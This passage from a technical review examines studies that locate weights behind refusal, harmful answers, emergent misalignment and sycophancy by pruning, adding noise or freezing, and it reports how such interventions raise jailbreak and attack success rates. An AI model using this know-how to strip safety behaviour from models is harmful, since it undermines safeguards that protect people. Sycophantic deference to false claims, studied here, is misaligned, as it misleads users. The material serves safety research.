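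A model with an accuracy of 0.5 has lost about 40% of its measurable ability, because it scores only 0.125 above random guessing, compared with 0.205 for the intact model. Wei and colleagues describe utility as largely unaffected, which is too generous for a model near 0.5.

The refusal test counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance. This probably explains much of the apparent compliance after removing the top-scoring weights. Nonsense is less of a concern for the set difference, but the utility benchmarks only compare the probabilities of given answers and don't check whether the model still writes coherent text. A judge that read the answers would have given stronger evidence.

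All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. The researchers used 420 of them to compute the scores and the other 100 to test the pruned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selected weights also matter for requests written in a different style. They chose the best cut-offs using the 100 test requests, so results on new requests would probably be somewhat worse.

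In one control experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in the 7B model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads were over 95% accurate. But removing the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the set difference did at the same level of utility. Recognising a harmful request and refusing it therefore need separate tests, because a head's output can reveal that a request is harmful even if the head contributes nothing to the refusal.

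Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, which made the 7B model slightly harder to attack. Removing 10% of the weights at random instead reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and weakened refusal. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores helped slightly, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores made the model easier to attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring weights may work against refusal. The scores can't show this, because a weight that strongly opposed refusal would have a high absolute score.

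### Adding noise to high-scoring weights

In April 2026, Qi and colleagues tested newer models by adding random noise to the top-ranked weights instead of removing them. They compared several scores with their own, Expected Safety Impact. It multiplies the gradient of a judge's safety rating by a standard deviation that represents the typical size of a change in the weight.

Their safety tests were stronger than those of 2024. They computed the scores on AdvBench but measured attack success on HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful text requests, and WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests inside elaborate prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a successful attack, so nonsense answers didn't count.

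The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench after noise was added to 1% of the weights. All the models except the first had been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | Expected Safety Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base version | 55.1% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
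| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

In the instruction-trained models, all three scores found weights that affected refusal more than random ones did. The scores were computed on AdvBench, but the effect carried over to test requests from other collections. SNIP did only slightly better than Wanda, so the gradient of the loss added little to the sizes of weights and activations. Expected Safety Impact found weights with a much larger effect than either.

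These results don't establish that the selected weights are safety-critical, because Qi and colleagues don't report utility after adding noise. The models are unlikely to have collapsed, since the strict judge counts only full compliance, which a collapsed model can't produce. But they may have lost substantial general ability.

The result for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B is hard to interpret. This model hadn't been through explicit safety training, so it probably had little refusal behaviour to disrupt. That may be why noise in the weights chosen by SNIP barely changed its answers. Yet noise in the weights chosen by Expected Safety Impact raised its attack success rate by 23 points. A base model can also fail to get a 5 because it rambles or ignores the instruction, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that it refuses less.

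The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If a weight with gradient $g_i$ changes by $\epsilon_i$, the first-order change in the safety rating is

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i g_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Gaussian noise is positive as often as it is negative, so according to this sum, adding it should make a model safer about half the time. But attack success rose in all eight models tested with Expected Safety Impact, so the noise must have been large enough for higher-order effects to matter. These effects could plausibly explain the rise in a safety-trained model, because training has pushed the safety rating close to a maximum and a large change in almost any direction lowers it. They don't explain it in the base model, which hasn't had safety training.

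### Does the noise test favour Expected Safety Impact?

How well a score does in a noise test depends on how much noise is added to each weight. If the noise added to weight $i$ has standard deviation $s_i$, the average squared first-order change it causes is $s_i^2 g_i^2$, so the best score for predicting this change is $s_i\,|g_i|$. This score has the same form as Expected Safety Impact if the noise in each matrix is proportional to the standard deviation of that matrix's weights. The gradient alone suits noise that is equally large everywhere, and SNIP suits noise proportional to each weight's size.

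For example, suppose two weights are in a matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02. Weight A is 0.05 with a gradient of 1, and weight B is 0.001 with a gradient of 3. For simplicity, both scores use the same gradients.

| Weight | SNIP score | Expected Safety Impact | Typical effect of noise with deviation 0.02 | First-order effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
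| B | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

Each score predicts the effect of the intervention it was designed for but not the effect of the other one. Qi and colleagues don't state how large their noise was, but unless it scaled with each weight's size, the test put SNIP at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would also remove the weights each score selected.

However, this bias probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The comparison also included GMT, a score equal to the size of the loss gradient, not multiplied by the weight. Noise should favour GMT over SNIP if it is the same size everywhere, or if it is scaled to each matrix and the scores rank weights within that matrix. But GMT had a smaller effect than SNIP in all eight models. On Llama 3 8B, it raised attack success to only 32.4%.

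Within a single matrix, the main difference between GMT and Expected Safety Impact is that GMT takes the gradient of the loss on given answers, while Expected Safety Impact takes the gradient of the judge's rating. The large difference between their results suggests that the judge's rating is a better guide to refusal than the loss. The standard deviation could also have contributed, because it changes how many weights each matrix supplies to the top 1%. Testing the rating without the standard deviation, and the loss with it, would separate these explanations.

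The standard deviation also affects which layers appear to hold the important weights. Qi and colleagues report that in ordinary models these weights are concentrated in the middle layers, mainly in the matrices that determine what information attention passes on, but also in the feed-forward layers. In mixture-of-experts models, they found most of them in the experts of the late layers. They compared layers by adding up each layer's scores, so a layer with more weights or a larger standard deviation gets a higher total even if its gradients are no larger. Wei and colleagues compared rankings instead and found that the top weights for safety and utility overlapped less in feed-forward layers than in attention layers.

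A training experiment gives some evidence for Expected Safety Impact that doesn't depend on noise. Qi and colleagues took base models and trained only the 1% of weights with the highest scores to refuse harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it to 32.7%, and training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. The score is therefore good at finding a small set of weights that can be trained to change refusal. But these models hadn't yet learned to refuse reliably, so the experiment can't show which weights a safety-trained model uses when it refuses.

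### Do different datasets select the same weights?

If a fixed group of weights produced refusals, a reliable score should find roughly the same group whichever harmful requests it was computed from. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, February 2026) tested this. It lists three requirements for a "safety region": changing the region should change safety behaviour, the change should leave other abilities alone, and different safety datasets should identify the same region. Earlier work had checked the first two requirements to some extent but not the third.

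They repeated the selection with ten safety datasets. One was the dataset from each method's original work, which for SNIP and Wanda came from AdvBench. They drew the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. For SNIP and Wanda, each dataset contained 128 examples. They measured overlap as the number of weights common to all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the range of results over four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several selection sizes. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns by how much the model's internal activations change without them.

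| Method | Overlap of ten selections | Overlap after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region that is independent of the dataset. They point out that an ideal method would give an overlap of 1. It also helps to compare the results with what chance would produce. If two selections each contain a random share $q$ of the weights, their expected overlap is about

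$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. For ten selections, the overlap would be $q^{10}/(1-(1-q)^{10})$, or about $10^{-19}$, so ten random selections from a model with 7 billion weights would almost certainly have no weight in common. SNIP's overlap was 0.29 when each selection contained 1% of the weights of the 7B Llama 2 model, so its selections were far from random.

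An overlap of 0.29 across ten selections also understates how much they share, because a weight stops counting as common if even one selection omits it. Suppose that 80% of each selection is common to all ten and the other 20% is unique to it. The union is then $0.8 + 10 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times the size of one selection, and the overlap is $0.8/2.8 \approx 0.29$. At the other extreme, if every weight outside the common group appeared in nine of the ten selections, the common group would make up only about 31% of each. So between about 31% and 80% of each SNIP selection was common to all ten datasets.

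The result also depends on how similar the datasets are. A selection can look stable across nine similar datasets and still change when a tenth from another source is added. Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama 3 8B, adding the datasets one at a time, and measured the overlap after removing the utility weights. The last of the nine datasets from PKU-SafeRLHF lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, but the dataset from a different source lowered it by 23.7% when it was added last.

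They also built five datasets, each covering a single subject, such as drugs or cybercrime. SNIP and Wanda tended to select more of the same weights for datasets that were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. But five datasets give only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. For SNIP on the 7B Llama 2 model, the correlations weren't statistically significant. The trend is plausible and fits the idea that part of each selection depends on the subject of the requests rather than on refusal itself.

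### How much of the overlap is specific to safety?

A high overlap doesn't show that a score has found weights for refusal, because some weights score high on any text. This is a particular concern for Wanda, whose score includes the size of the weight, which doesn't change with the dataset. Suppose one weight is four times as large as any other in its row, and the activation norms in that row differ by at most a factor of three. This weight ranks first in its row whether the requests are about weapons or cooking. Activation norms can also be stable across datasets, if the same few very large activations appear on many kinds of text.

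Li and colleagues don't compare Wanda's selections with selections based on weight size alone, so we don't know exactly how much size contributes. But their utility results put a lower limit on how much of the overlap is general. In the 7B Llama 2 model, Wanda's overlap was 0.57 when selecting 1% of weights. After they removed the top 1% of weights for utility, the overlap fell to 0.31.

Let $N$ be the number of weights that appear in any of the ten selections, so that $0.57N$ are common to all of them. If $a$ of the common weights also rank high for utility, removing the utility weights takes at least $a$ weights out of the union as well. The new overlap is then at least

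$$\frac{0.57N-a}{N-a}$$

For this to be no more than 0.31, $a$ must be at least $0.377N$, so at least about two thirds of the weights that Wanda selected with all ten safety datasets also ranked in the top 1% on ordinary instructions. The same calculation for SNIP, whose overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.20, gives at least 39%.

Much of Wanda's apparent stability thus comes from weights that matter for ordinary text. This is what we would expect if weight size and consistently large activations determined most of its ranking. SNIP also multiplies by the weight, so size contributes to its overlap too, but its gradients may vary more between datasets. Wanda's higher overlap is therefore not good evidence that it finds refusal weights more reliably than SNIP. Selecting weights by size alone and counting how many appear in all ten Wanda selections would directly test how much of Wanda's overlap comes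 from size.

The overlap is still far above chance after the utility weights are removed. The remaining weights could include a core set for refusal, but they could also include weights for other things that the ten datasets share and the utility dataset lacks, such as questions about crime or the wording of an apology. Also removing the weights that score highly on harmless questions about the same subjects, or on polite refusals unrelated to safety, would help distinguish these possibilities.

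Some of the disagreement between datasets is probably noise, since 128 examples is a small sample for ranking billions of individual weights, and Mishra couldn't reproduce importance scores even for single neurons. If larger samples from the same source gave much more similar selections, sampling noise would explain part of the low overlap, though the differences between sources would remain.

Unstable selections can still have the same effect on behaviour. Because weights can serve overlapping functions or work together, disrupting either of two largely different groups might be enough to weaken refusal. Li and colleagues measured which weights the methods selected, but not the effects of changing each selection. They present their results as a test of consistency that doesn't overturn the methods' earlier successes. The noise test by Qi and colleagues supports this caution, since weights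 selected on AdvBench also affected refusals on HarmBench. However, the low overlap does undermine the claim that any one of these selections is the complete set of weights behind refusal.

### Freezing weights during further training

Developers often train a finished model further on new data, and this can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. If a score found the weights behind refusal, a developer could try to prevent the damage by freezing them (keeping them fixed while the others change). Studies disagree on whether this works.

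Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in the 7B Llama 2 model, then trained the model on small sets of general instructions. The table shows the attack success rate after training.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

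Freezing weights helped only when the researchers froze a large part of the model and trained it on very few examples. They suggest that training may have created new routes around the frozen weights. Even the improvement from 53% to 23% may not depend on which weights were frozen, because a model changes less when two thirds of its weights are frozen. The comparison doesn't include a model with the same share of weights frozen at random.

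Qi and colleagues report much better protection. They trained three instruction-following models on news classification, medical questions or arithmetic, and claim that safety degraded by no more than 1%, though their detailed results are slightly less favourable. The attack success rate rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench, where one point is four requests, and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak. Training randomly chosen weights was far worse, raising the rates by 8.8 to 11.4 points and 15.3 to 17.8 points. The protected models learned the new tasks just as well. On arithmetic, for instance, Llama 3 8B improved from 71.1% to 78.0% with protection and to 77.8% when randomly chosen weights were trained.

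The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other:

| | Wei and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B |
| Weights that training could change | All except the highest-scoring | Only the lowest-scoring |
| Share of weights trained | A third or more | 10% |
| Training data | Up to 100 general instructions | Thousands of examples of one task |
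| Test of refusal | List of refusal phrases | Judge model |
| Comparison | Training with nothing frozen | Training a random 10% |

The most important difference is probably which weights remained free to change. Freezing the highest-scoring weights leaves many with moderate scores, which together can still have a large effect. If scores follow an exponential distribution, freezing the top 10% leaves weights that account for about 67% of the total score, and freezing the top two thirds leaves about 6%. Letting training change only the lowest-scoring 10% leaves just 0.5%. Real scores have a different distribution, but the order would be the same.

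The 2026 result is therefore good evidence that Expected Safety Impact can identify weights that are safe to train on harmless data. The experiment froze 90% of the model, so it isn't evidence that freezing a small group of safety-critical weights is enough. The comparison with a random 10% shows that the choice of weights mattered, which the 2024 experiment couldn't show. But Qi and colleagues don't compare their method with training the whole model, so it is unclear how much damage the method would prevent in normal practice.

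Their other comparison, with a variant of SafeNeuron, is less informative. The variant raised the attack success rate on HarmBench by 7.7 to 9.9 points, almost as much as training random weights did. As they describe it, the variant trained safety-related weights that didn't overlap with those for general ability and froze the rest. That is close to the opposite of freezing the weights behind refusal, so the poor result is not surprising.

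Li and colleagues mention two further studies in which freezing did preserve refusal, one using SafeNeuron and the other freezing several consecutive middle layers. But when Li and colleagues tried to repeat the procedure for locating those layers, they couldn't reproduce the original measurements of how often the models refused harmless questions. The layers that seemed most important also changed with the set of questions. Freezing whole layers might still work without precise boundaries, but a developer couldn't rely on this procedure to choose the layers.

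Both experiments compared above used only harmless training data. A first-order score predicts the effect of small changes, and training on deliberately harmful examples could push even low-scoring weights far enough to matter. Freezing also depends on the developer controlling the training. A company that trains models on its customers' data can enforce the freeze, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train all of them.

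### Repairing refusal after training

A developer can also let training change everything and restore the affected weights afterwards. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, chose this approach partly because of the poor results from freezing. They work with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They first build a safer reference model by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If $W_0$ is an additional matrix before the last stage of safety training and $W_a$ is the same matrix after it, the reference uses

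$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets how far to continue in the same direction. They then select safety-related weights in the reference model, using the size of each weight in a simplified version of the matrix that preserves its outputs on refusals. This is not a first-order Taylor score. Finally, they compare these weights with the corresponding ones in the newly trained model and copy the reference values into layers where they differ most.

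They tested the repair on Llama 3 8B after training the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, which made this a harder test than training on harmless data. The repair lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 20.4%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 95%. It worked much less well when the original safety training had consisted only of imitating good answers, lowering the share from 53.3% to 46.6%.

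The copied weights come from a model that is safer than the original, so the improvement doesn't depend only on selecting the right ones. Yi and colleagues also report that, after they exaggerated the safety training, several methods of selecting weights largely agreed. Li and colleagues instead tested agreement between datasets. When they applied the NLSR selection to ten datasets, the overlap was 0.39 for Llama 3 8B and only 0.01 for a Mistral model. After they removed the utility weights, it fell to 0.08 and 0.001. A repair can evidently restore much of a model's refusal behaviour even when the selected weights depend heavily on the data.

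## Can weights behind other rare or unwanted behaviours be singled out?

First-order scores can pick out a tiny set of weights whose removal makes a language model much less likely to write harmful answers or to give in to a user's false claims. In both cases, researchers had examples of the behaviour to compute the scores on. The removed weights also supported related abilities that the utility data didn't cover, such as answering harmless financial questions or accepting a correction from a textbook.

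### Weights that support harmful answers

The studies in the previous section looked for weights that make a model refuse. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that a model uses to write a harmful answer once its refusals have failed. They studied three safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. For each model, they collected answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, written by a version of the same model that no longer refused. They then computed a first-order score that keeps its sign:

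$$b_j = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[w_j\,g_{j,x}\right]$$

Here $g_{j,x}$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answer $x$. If $b_j$ is positive, removing weight $j$ should make the harmful answers less likely. For utility, they used absolute scores on 412 harmless instructions, since a large change in either direction could damage the model. They then removed the set difference, which contained only 5 to 10 weights per million.

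Keeping the sign of the scores worked better in this study than earlier results suggested. When Datta and colleagues removed the weights with the most extreme scores, the models collapsed whichever sign the scores had. Here, removing weights that supported harmful answers made the models safer, and removing weights with the opposite sign made them more harmful. One likely reason is that the set difference keeps weights that matter for everything from being removed. Another is that safety training pushes a model away from harmful answers, so the loss on those answers isn't at a minimum and the gradients from different examples may not cancel.

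StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, measured harm by rating answers from 0 to 1 for how willing and how specific they were. Nonsense gets a low rating, which avoids the main weakness of counting refusal phrases. The table shows average ratings before and after pruning under five adversarial tests. A dash means the test didn't work on the unpruned model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
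|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many-shot | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Most of the reductions are large, but they vary widely. In a milder version of the many-shot test, the pruned Llama model was no safer than the unpruned one (0.245 against 0.218).

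The hardest test combined two attacks, prefilling and refusal ablation, so that the model could hardly refuse. On held-out AdvBench requests, pruning lowered the Llama model's rating from 0.79 to about 0.14 and reduced its accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five points. On HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, pruning lowered the rating only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 32B Qwen model scored about 0.06 on AdvBench but 0.46 on HEx-PHI. Orgad and colleagues chose the thresholds somewhat differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. But the selected weights probably also depend on the style of the AdvBench requests, as they did in the studies of refusal.

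### Controls

A random set of weights is a weak control, because most single weights in a large model hardly matter. Orgad and colleagues used a slightly stronger one by drawing the same number of weights from each matrix, with nearly the same distribution of sizes. Removing these weights changed neither harmful answers nor utility. This rules out the idea that deleting any weights of that size from those matrices would have the same effect as deleting the selected ones.

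In the second, more informative control, they left the top-ranked weights in place and removed a similar number ranked just below them. This also made harmful answers less common, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did, and the difference grew under stronger attacks. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked weights damaged instruction following more than removing the top-ranked ones. The score therefore ranks weights usefully, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that produce harmful answers and weights that don't.

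They also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using the models' own answers to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the harmfulness of answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. They conclude that the method can separate only some abilities from the rest of the model.

The comparison is uneven, though. A useful harmful answer requires facts, and StrongREJECT rates specific answers higher, so a model that has lost factual knowledge should score lower. But a model can answer trivia questions without any of the weights specific to harmful requests. The utility data may also have contributed to the result, because ordinary instructions need factual knowledge and the set difference protects the weights they use. A better comparison would be another narrow behaviour that little else depends on, such as writing limericks.

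### From one kind of harm to another

If different kinds of harmful answers share a mechanism, scores computed on one kind should also identify weights that matter for others. Orgad and colleagues computed scores on a single category, such as malware, excluding every request that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Removing the selected weights substantially reduced harmful answers in nearly all the other categories, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

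The selected weights also overlapped far more between two kinds of harm than between harm and trivia. This is weaker evidence than the behavioural result, because trivia answers are a few words long and harmful answers are often long sets of instructions. Some of the shared weights may be involved in writing long instructions, whether harmful or not. Harmless step-by-step instructions would be a fairer comparison than trivia.

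The removed weights don't contain the harmful knowledge itself, since the pruned models largely regained the ability to write harmful answers after training on a small set of harmful examples. The recovery was incomplete, though. A second judge rated many of the new answers as less useful to a malicious person than those from unpruned models with the same training, and some had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content. Anyone who can train a pruned model can still undo much of the protection.

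### Does safety training separate the weights?

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning removed harmful answers more easily from safety-trained models than from models without safety training. For a loss of at most five points of trivia accuracy, pruning could lower the harm rating under prefilling by 92% in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and by 48% in the version without safety training.

OLMo 3 7B's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so its results are more detailed. The table shows the largest reduction in harm for the same five-point loss, first with the model's refusals in place and then after the researchers disabled them.

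| Latest training stage | Refusals in place | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage (base model) | 37% | |
| Mid-training | 46% | |
| Long documents | 70% | |
| Imitating good answers | 82% | 39% |
| Learning from preferences | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After the model was trained to imitate good answers, pruning worked mainly by making it refuse more, so disabling refusals removed most of the benefit. After it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, pruning also weakened its ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights.

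This is plausible, but each stage also adds more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. The Qwen results don't show the same contrast. Pruning reduced harm by 93.5% in the 14B model before instruction training and by 96.3% after it. They point out that the model already refused or gave warnings on 48% of the harmful requests before instruction training, so its earlier training data probably included examples of refusal. Separation also varied with size among the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models. They found none at 1.5B, separation with a significant loss of utility at 7B, and the clearest separation at 14B and 32B.

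### What else the pruned models lost

Average accuracy on six sets of reasoning questions fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in the 14B Qwen model. Random guessing would score about 0.375, so Llama lost about a fifth of its accuracy above chance and Qwen about a seventh. Orgad and colleagues describe general ability as largely preserved, which is fair for trivia, where accuracy fell by only four points in each model, but slightly overstated for reasoning.

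The damage was much greater on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama refused 2% of ordinary questions about financial advice before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models rarely refused, but after pruning the 14B version apologised in 73% of its answers, usually before going on to answer the question. Some of the removed weights evidently help a model identify requests that are acceptable to answer.

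Pruned models also nearly always refused to explain why a request was harmful. When the researchers supplied the first few words of the explanation, the models could usually continue it, though the rated quality fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that writing a harmful answer and understanding the harm depend on different weights. The evidence is good for explaining harm but weaker for recognizing it, because the pruned Llama model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

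### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on bad advice about one subject sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether they could remove the weights behind this spread before the training.

They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. For each set, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They computed signed scores for these answers on the original model and removed the selected weights from it. Then they trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

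The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the chosen subject about as well as unpruned ones, but gave fewer malicious answers on other subjects. Removing weights selected using one subject usually also reduced this spread when the models were trained on another. Removing random weights did not, and removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally. The spread and the harmful answers therefore seem to depend mostly on different weights, even though both involve harmful text.

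A first-order score can apparently identify weights that matter for a behaviour the model doesn't yet have. This makes some sense, because the gradient on the bad answers also determines the first step training would take towards them. But the test of the spread used only eight open-ended questions, each in two formats, and the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the lowest rate of misaligned answers after training on the same subject. If they measured that rate on the same eight questions, the results will look somewhat better than they should. In one case, pruning weights selected from the extreme sports data also significantly reduced the 14B Qwen model's coding ability.

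### Deference to users' false claims

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, a form of sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied nearly the same pruning method to this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed signed scores on 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For the utility score, they averaged absolute values over 512 other examples, half general instructions and half factual questions without a suggestion from the user. They removed 1,000 weights from each model, roughly one in ten million.

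The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer before and after pruning. The selection examples used only the first kind of wording.

| Pressure from the user | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording used in the selection | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| More natural wording | 54.2% → 35.7% | 53.5% → 31.6% |
| Objecting after the model answers | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
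| Giving an argument for the wrong answer | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed none of these rates by more than about half a point. The effect also held on questions that weren't used to select the weights. It didn't consistently extend to other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a user's poor work.

Neither pruned model's score fell by more than 3.7 points on any of 12 standard benchmarks. Shapira and colleagues also gave the models sorting tasks with made-up labels to test whether they could still learn from examples in a prompt, and found no clear loss. An engineer with only these results would conclude that pruning had removed an unwanted behaviour with almost no harm to the models' other abilities.

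They then tested whether the models would still accept a correction from a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert. They measured how much each claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the combined probability of all the other answers.

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| A user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
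| A reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning weakened the influence of a user's false claim by 35% and that of a reliable source's true claim by 53%, so it reduced the useful ability more than the unwanted one. In Qwen, the figures were 42% and 25%, which is a better result but still a considerable loss of the useful ability.

To illustrate the loss in Llama, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 5%. A shift of 6.14 would raise this to 96%, and the model would accept the correction. A shift of 2.86 would raise it only to 48%, and the model might well keep its mistake.

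Here the utility measure missed an ability. The utility data contained no corrections from reliable sources, so the set difference couldn't protect the weights that process them. None of the 12 benchmarks tested for the loss, and the researchers found it only because they suspected that sycophancy was part of a more general tendency to update on new information.

A second selection of weights supports this explanation. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the procedure using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the 1,000 weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original selection, whereas two random selections would share almost none. Only about 1% of the weights selected for answering trivia questions matched it, so the overlap doesn't come from answering factual questions in general.

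When the sycophancy selection was repeated with newly drawn examples, 85% of the selected weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen stayed the same (IoU 0.74 and 0.54). Selections can thus be fairly stable even for single weights, at least when the examples come from the same sources and only the most extreme scores are selected. The 39% and 30% matches between the two tendencies are well below the 85% and 70% for the same behaviour, so the two tendencies share some weights but not all.

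One remedy is to add corrections from reliable sources to the utility data, so that the set difference would exclude many of the shared weights. It is not known whether pruning only the remaining weights would reduce deference, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that separating the two tendencies will require further training. The link also appears in models that have not been pruned. Claude Opus 5 followed users' suggestions less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed reliable sources less often (27% against 98%).

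A written instruction to resist pressure lowered Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, a better result than pruning achieved. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. In Qwen, the same instruction lowered the rate of giving in by only three points.

Removing so few weights doesn't guarantee that a first-order estimate will be accurate. To first order, the predicted effect of removing a set $A$ is the sum of its weights' scores. The next term in the expansion is

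$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\in A} w_j^2\,h_{jj} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\substack{j,k\in A\\ j\neq k}} w_j\,w_k\,h_{jk}$$

where $h_{jk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights $j$ and $k$. A set of 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairs, and the score ignores all of them. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a very sparse change can have a large second-order effect if the curvature is concentrated on the selected weights. They therefore use the scores only to choose weights and measure the effects by removing them.

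### "Unsafe tickets"

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove harmful behaviour without computing gradients. They propose that safety-trained models still contain small parts responsible for unsafe answers. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small part that could do the same job if trained alone.

Their score is a ratio of two Wanda scores, so it isn't a Taylor score. They compute one on the model's unsafe answers and the other on its safe ones, counting only the tokens of the answers. If $a^u_j$ and $a^s_j$ are the norms of input $j$ on unsafe and safe answers, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

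$$I_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,a^u_j}{|W_{ij}|\,a^s_j + \epsilon} \approx \frac{a^u_j}{a^s_j}$$

Because the constant $\epsilon$ is small, the size of the weight nearly cancels out of the ratio, so all but the smallest weights on the same input get almost the same score. The ratio therefore mainly reflects how much more active an input is during unsafe answers, and depends little on each weight's effect.

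The method prunes one matrix at a time and stops after removing about 3% of the model's weights, at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed. These are the results of its best version:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
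| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

The pruned models were much safer, but Si and colleagues understate the loss of utility when they call it minimal. After pruning, Mistral 7B refused almost half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. Pruning also made that model harder to attack. The success rate of GCG fell from 53.2% to 17.5%, that of PAIR from 54.0% to 21.8%, and that of TAP from 51.2% to 13.5%.

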